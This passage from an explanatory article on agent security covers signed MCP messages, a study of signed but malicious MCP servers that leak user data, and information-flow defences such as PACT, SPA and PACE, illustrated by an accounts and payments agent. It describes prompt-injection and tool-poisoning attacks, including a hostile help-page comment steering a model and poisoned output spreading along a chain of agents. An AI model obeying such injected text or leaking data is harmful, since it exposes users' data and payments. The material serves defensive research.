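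The NSA recommends signing sensitive MCP messages but also says that outputs should never be "implicitly trusted", even when they come from vetted components. Each output should count as untrusted input to the next step, with checks on length, content and hidden instructions. The agency warns that a downstream agent may take an earlier agent's output as instructions, so that one poisoned result affects a whole chain of agents. Signing messages is compatible with distrusting their content because signatures and content filters protect against different failures.

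Developers should also be careful about using the word "verified" in the software. If a signed web page has that word or a green tick beside it, a person may think somebody checked the facts. The label "Signed by the web-fetching tool" is longer but accurate.

### Signed servers that disclose data

A company may trust a tool because its publisher signed the code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* finds that this signature does not prevent the tool from disclosing data it receives.

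The researchers wrote MCP servers for documents, databases, web access, code checking and mail. Each server had a clean release and several signed updates that contained hidden code but still did the advertised job. In one example, the user gives a text-recognition tool a salary sheet and later an invoice. The tool is allowed to send invoices to an outside recognition service, but the salary sheet reaches that service too. The signature is valid and the destination is on the approved list.

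Each attack ran three times under each defence, for 153 runs per defence. The researchers planted unique markers in the protected data and watched for them at the destinations.

| Defence | Runs in which protected data reached an unauthorised destination |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 |
| The same, plus labels on each tool reply | 108 |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 |
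| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 |
| Germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent forwarded the data itself, so the tool's code was responsible for 108.

The study also tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence released by Meta that controls which files and destinations a tool may use. It stopped a direct transfer to an unlisted host. But in all seven of its configurations, it let the tool send data from earlier calls to a destination the company had approved. A list of destinations can't prevent this because only the contents of the request are wrong.

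Germline execution, the researchers' own design, limits what the tool's code can read:

1. The software starts the tool once, without any user data, and keeps that clean process.
2. For each call, it groups the possible recipients by the data each may receive.
3. It makes one temporary copy of the clean process for each group and gives the copy only that group's data.
4. It delivers a request only from the copy that serves its destination, and discards every copy after the call.

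In the salary example, the copy that contacts the recognition service never receives the salary sheet, so the hidden code cannot disclose it. A call that needs only one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, and each further copy adds about 56 milliseconds.

The counts don't show how common such tools are, because the researchers wrote the malicious releases themselves. The design also depends on correctly labeled data and doesn't cover information leaked through timing. A company can't copy a remote server such as the supplier's, so it has to assume that any reply from that server may contain any data it has ever been allowed to receive.

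These signatures cover a tool's code, and the supplier's signature on invoice 4471 covers a result. Neither limits what a server does with the data it receives, so the accounts agent should send the supplier only the data needed to find an invoice.

### Using origin to limit what a result may influence

Verified origin is most useful when software uses it to decide what a result may affect. This is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by its source and enforces rules on where each kind may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a web page that an agent can safely summarise but should not use to determine who receives an email. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems the survey describes, apply such rules while an agent runs.

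Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, apply the rules to each argument of a tool call. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for it. Data from the user ranks above tool output, which ranks above external data. For a value v going into argument i, the main checks are:

```text
trust(v) ≥ minimum trust for argument i
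no origin of v is on argument i's forbidden list
```

When an agent combines two values a and b, the new value keeps both sets of origins and the lower level of trust:

```text
origins(new) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)
trust(new)   = min(trust(a), trust(b))
```

For payments, the company could write rules like these:

| Argument of the payment tool | Acceptable sources |
|---|---|
| Account number | An invoice with the supplier's valid signature, if the number is also on the confirmed list |
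| Amount | An invoice with the supplier's valid signature, up to the spending limit |
| Reference text | Any source |

The hostile comment on the help page could then end up in the reference text, but it could not change the account number, even if the model followed the comment's instructions.

PACT gives external data low trust unless a trusted attestation for that tool sets a different level. A verified supplier signature could serve as this attestation for the amount and account number. It should not raise the trust level of everything the supplier sends, including a free-text note on the invoice.

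On the AgentDojo benchmark, PACT blocked all attacks with the three strongest of five models. It completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, but this was 8 to 16 points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. Given correct origins and roles on smaller test suites, PACT completed every task and blocked every attack. On 20 real MCP tools, its automatic methods identified the right role for 87.1% of arguments and the right origin for 77.4% of values. Signed results could remove some of this guesswork when data first arrives, but the software would still have to track each value after a model has handled it.

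A summary is the hardest case, because a model can mix its sources in every sentence. *SPA* (2026) therefore gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model read. If the accounts agent summarises a signed invoice together with an unsigned web page, the summary gets the web page's lower trust level. Otherwise an attacker could raise the trust level of hostile text by getting a model to rewrite it. Under this rule, one untrusted page in a long context can prevent an agent from acting on anything its model writes. Values that software copies directly from a signed object don't have this problem.

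The labels also have to stay reliable when the accounts agent passes a value to the payments agent. If the accounts agent attached a label such as "origin: supplier" to its message, anyone who had taken over that agent could attach the same label to a false number. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) avoids this with a layer that handles all MCP traffic and keeps its own record of where each value came from. Agents pass on references to values, and the layer uses its record instead of labels in the message to determine how trusted each value is. When one agent sends untrusted data to another, the layer marks the second agent's context as untrusted too.

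This layer protects its records with a MAC and must handle every message, so it suits agents that one company runs. The payments agent doesn't need such a layer to confirm that the supplier is the origin, because it can verify the JWS itself.

Origin alone may not be enough to decide whether a payment should go ahead. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before it runs, looking at both where its data came from and what the user's request authorised. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, the system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an unprotected agent. The tested version could reinstate some calls that the origin check had blocked, so the paper's formal guarantees do not fully apply to it.

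Li and colleagues switched off parts of the system in turn and found that most of the security came from checking what the user had authorised. For example, if the finance team has asked the payments agent to pay open invoices of up to 2,000 euros, the agent can pay invoice 4471. It should refuse an invoice for 12,500 euros from the same supplier, even if the signature is valid.
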